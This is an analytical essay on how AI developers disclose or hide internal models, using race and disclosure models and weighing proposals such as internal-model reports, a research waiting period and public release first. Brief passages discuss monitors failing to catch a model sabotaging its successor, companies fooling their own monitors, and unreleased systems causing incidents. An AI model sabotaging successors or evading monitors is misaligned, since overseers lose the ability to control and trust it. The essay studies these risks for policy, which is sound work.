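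Reputation can also enforce a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this. By the same logic, a company that dropped the practice would lose recruits. However, this is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and this pressure works only for practices that recruits can observe.

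In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the matter to the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection applies most strongly to promises that a company can rewrite when they become expensive to keep, and less to laws or contracts with outside parties, which are harder to rewrite.

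The promise has to cover what the developer will report as well as when. American drug companies must publish the results of their clinical trials. *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* finds that companies facing intense competition publish sooner, but also alter their declared research aims more heavily and more often add links to favourably worded articles. An AI developer that promised only to publish "safety results" within 30 days could similarly meet the deadline but change the tests. Naming the tests in advance would prevent that, although the developer would need a way to replace a test once models can pass it easily.

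### Why more disclosure is not always better

Governments could also pay developers to disclose, or give them legal advantages for doing so. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that each receive private signs of whether a risky project is worthwhile and compete to invest first. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, competition uses up all the profit, and how much they disclose does not affect welfare. If they differ in how much they disclose, welfare is highest when the difference is largest. Policies that push every firm towards disclosure may therefore backfire, especially when competition is severe.

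When firms choose their own disclosure policies, a moderate subsidy is best because it makes their choices less alike. In a simplified case where two firms each disclose independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one discloses is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is one half, but only 18% when a generous subsidy raises p to 90%.

The result is a reason to be cautious about subsidising all AI developers to share early research findings. It is less relevant to reports on dangerous models, because the firms in the paper are deciding whether to invest in a project, and the public may need to know about a hazard regardless of the effect on investment.

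Governments can also affect disclosure through the rewards for secrecy. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms can disclose or hide an intermediate breakthrough that would speed up the final innovation. Very large rewards for winning can discourage disclosure, and so can strong prior-use protection, the legal right to keep using an invention that someone else later patents. Firms then lose little by hiding the breakthrough, but hiding it slows innovation overall. The first condition probably holds in AI, since developers expect enormous rewards from being first.

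### How hidden capability undermines restraint

A mutual promise to slow down is only as good as each side's view of the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate:

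e^(αA − βB)

Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Suppose both firms start level with safety research, and the rate of disaster is a constant, λ, whenever the leader is above it. Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. As a multiple of current profit, moving at speed g forever (pacing) is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each firm. Moving at full speed forever (racing) is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Both firms therefore prefer pacing when:

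λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the extra growth in profit from racing together, and the left side is the danger.

Firms may race even if they would all prefer to slow down, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the firms can't sustain pacing if λ is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times isn't.

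Those results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Now let an internal model become visible, earn money and create danger only after a lag, L. Each firm paces for as long as its rival appears to, and races forever once it sees that the rival has cheated. A cheat gets L of undetected racing, and then keeps its lead because both firms are moving at full speed. Cheating is worth:

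(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(k + β(1 − g)), where k = r − α + βg + λ

The first part is the profit before the rival reacts, and the second is the profit afterwards. A longer lag gives more weight to the first part, which is the more profitable one. Pacing survives only if cheating is worth no more than pacing. Keeping the earlier numbers and setting r at 3, with time in years, gives these limits:

| Rate of disaster while racing | Chance of a disaster within a year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
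|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | None |
| 0.6 | 45% | 1.1 months |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 55% | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 7.3 months |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any lag |

These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. If all the rates were a tenth as large, each limit would be ten times as long, and a lag of a few months would hardly matter. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. When the danger is moderate, a shorter lag can make restraint possible, and embedded evaluators are one way to shorten it.

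In earlier models, a developer hid its progress because it feared that a rival would speed up. Here, the same fear keeps both firms from racing, but only if each expects that the other would soon find out if it raced.

However, two firms that can see each other perfectly may still race because each expects the other to. Racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model. The model also assumes that an internal AI system is harmless until the firm deploys it. Mills reports that unreleased systems caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If internal systems are dangerous before deployment, a long lag also leaves outsiders unaware of a risk they face.

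### When it is dangerous to know a rival's position

Other models of AI races are less favourable to openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that danger tends to increase as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) described two opposing effects. A competitor can be careful if it learns that its rival is far away in capability, but may cut corners if it learns that its rival is close.

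A simplified version of the 2016 model has both effects. Each of two developers has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each chooses a level of care, also between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will be safe. Care slows a developer down, so the winner is the one with the higher capability minus care. Each developer values only winning with a safe system.

If each developer knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its care at half that capability. A winner with a capability of 0.8 sets care at 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If both capabilities are known, the weaker developer drops all care to try to win, and the stronger one can set care no higher than its lead. For the same winner, the risk rises to 90% against a rival at 0.7 and falls to 40% against a rival at 0.2. Openness therefore changes which races are dangerous in this example, but the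 risk averaged over all pairs of developers is 67% either way.

This model predicts that openness does harm when developers are close together, as the leading AI developers are. But it assumes that each developer chooses its level of care once and can't respond to what the other does. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, and openness helps them because it makes their threats to respond credible. Revealing capabilities is therefore more likely to reduce risk if developers have already agreed on a slower pace, or at least expect each other to keep to one. Otherwise, they may only learn how close the race is.

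Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the benefit of commitment devices depends on the circumstances. In their model, firms in a large enough market race towards artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value. Such firms would have reason to welcome a rule that bound all of them.

### Three proposals

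Current proposals change different parts of the disclosure decision:

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Main effect on its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models | Answer a standard list of questions regularly | Outsiders have less doubt about what it has |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days | A secret lead is worth less |
| Public release first | Release a model for 90 days before using it in AI research | It can't get the research benefit without disclosing |

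### Reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts for developers to report about any model that they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data. On capability, the list includes:

- how the model is related to the company's public ones
- its scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research
- the share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to such models
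- any large difference from public models in areas such as hacking

Other questions concern how long the model works without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether the company has tried to fool its own monitors, and who can use the model.

A rule could require developers to report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The schedule matters as much as what they report because, in Dye's model, a developer can hide poor results when outsiders think it may have none. If it has to report by a fixed date and doesn't, outsiders know it is withholding something. Existing laws don't specify these details.

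Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators before the public. They also suggest replacing exact computing figures with normalised ones, which reveal less about strategy, and using tests that developers already run for public releases, which saves work. Anthropic has already published a summary figure of this kind, an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. The tests may soon be less useful because the best models are approaching the top scores.

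Confidential reports lower the cost of disclosure, but they don't help two rivals restrain each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival has to learn about the progress, and a report that stays with a regulator doesn't help it learn any sooner. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing only whether each company stayed within an agreed limit. Rivals would then see a breach without learning how the company made its progress.

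### A waiting period

Amodei's second essay outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

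The rule weakens one reason for secrecy, though it doesn't require disclosure. During the wait, the developer can't use the model for its most valuable internal purpose, so the chips that would have run it can serve customers instead. The developer also gains less from a hidden lead if it can't immediately use it to build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January to improve security and safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, it would add up to only 12 weeks.

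Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates of how much time each step would gain:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that the pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain. The first row also depends on the rule applying to every small improvement, while Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could avoid the rule by making many small updates, unless the agency counted them together.

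The theory of mutual commitment would predict a shorter wait for a company acting alone (14 days) than for companies bound by a law (60 to 90 days). A company that waits alone falls behind with each generation, while a law also delays its domestic rivals. Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful practice, but outsiders can't see whether the company is keeping to it. Embedded evaluators could check which models its researchers use.

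### Releasing the model first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that this would help developers find alignment problems, alert governments, and prevent one company from gaining too much power.

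He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule, partly because faster progress makes the same delay matter more. Releasing a model also takes work that using it in research doesn't, including misuse filters, arrangements with cloud companies, legal checks and training in tasks such as making slides. If new models begin to replace workers, each release may also bring a political reaction that a company could avoid by keeping the model private.

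The benefit of selling access may shrink compared with the benefit of building better AI first. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The letter estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that training, experiments and internal use took more than 70% of its computing power. If these estimates are right, Anthropic's internal use is growing much faster than its customers'. They don't show that Anthropic is withholding better models, since staff can also use public ones.

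Patel's rule would make a model's research value a reason to disclose it. Suppose selling access to a model would bring in 10, releasing it would cost 15, and using it for research is worth 100. Without the rule, the developer keeps the model private and gets 100, because also releasing it would reduce the total to 95. Now suppose the rule's 90-day wait reduces the research value to 80. Releasing the model then brings 80 + 10 − 15 = 75, while keeping it private brings nothing. A developer that secretly broke the rule would still get 100, so this proposal also requires inspectors.

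### Objections to early release

The most serious objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, as many of the employees in Mills's account believe. Patel replies that a model too unsafe for the public is even less safe to put in charge of building its successor. If monitors can't detect the model helping someone make a weapon, they can't be relied on to detect it sabotaging the next model. A developer could still take as long as it needed to build safeguards before release.

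The reply is convincing for models that might act against their developers, but weaker for misuse. A model that does whatever it is told may be fairly safe among a few hundred vetted researchers but very dangerous among millions of strangers. The developer would then have to stop determined users from getting round the safeguards, a problem that matters much less for internal research. Safety in public use also may not carry over to research. AdamYedidia supports the proposal but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident would show that a model was safe to use for building its successor, which is a different job with other opportunities to do harm.

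Release also helps foreign rivals. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals couldn't use them for it while American companies waited. That wouldn't stop distillation, since a copier can train on ordinary answers about coding or mathematics. Three months of access to a new model before its owner can fully use it could seriously reduce the owner's lead, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. Lifland argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

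The rule might even make developers less careful. The 90 days begin only when the model is public, so each extra week of testing would delay the model's use in research by a week. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. In other conditions firms wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience, and Patel's rule would help with that. But the leading developers have similar technology and much to gain from being first, so deploying too early seems the greater risk.

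Requiring outside testing before release, as Amodei proposes, would limit rushed releases. Another solution would be to count the time a model spends with licensed evaluators towards the 90 days. Developers would then have less reason to rush, but the public and rivals would have less time with each model before its developer used it to build the next.
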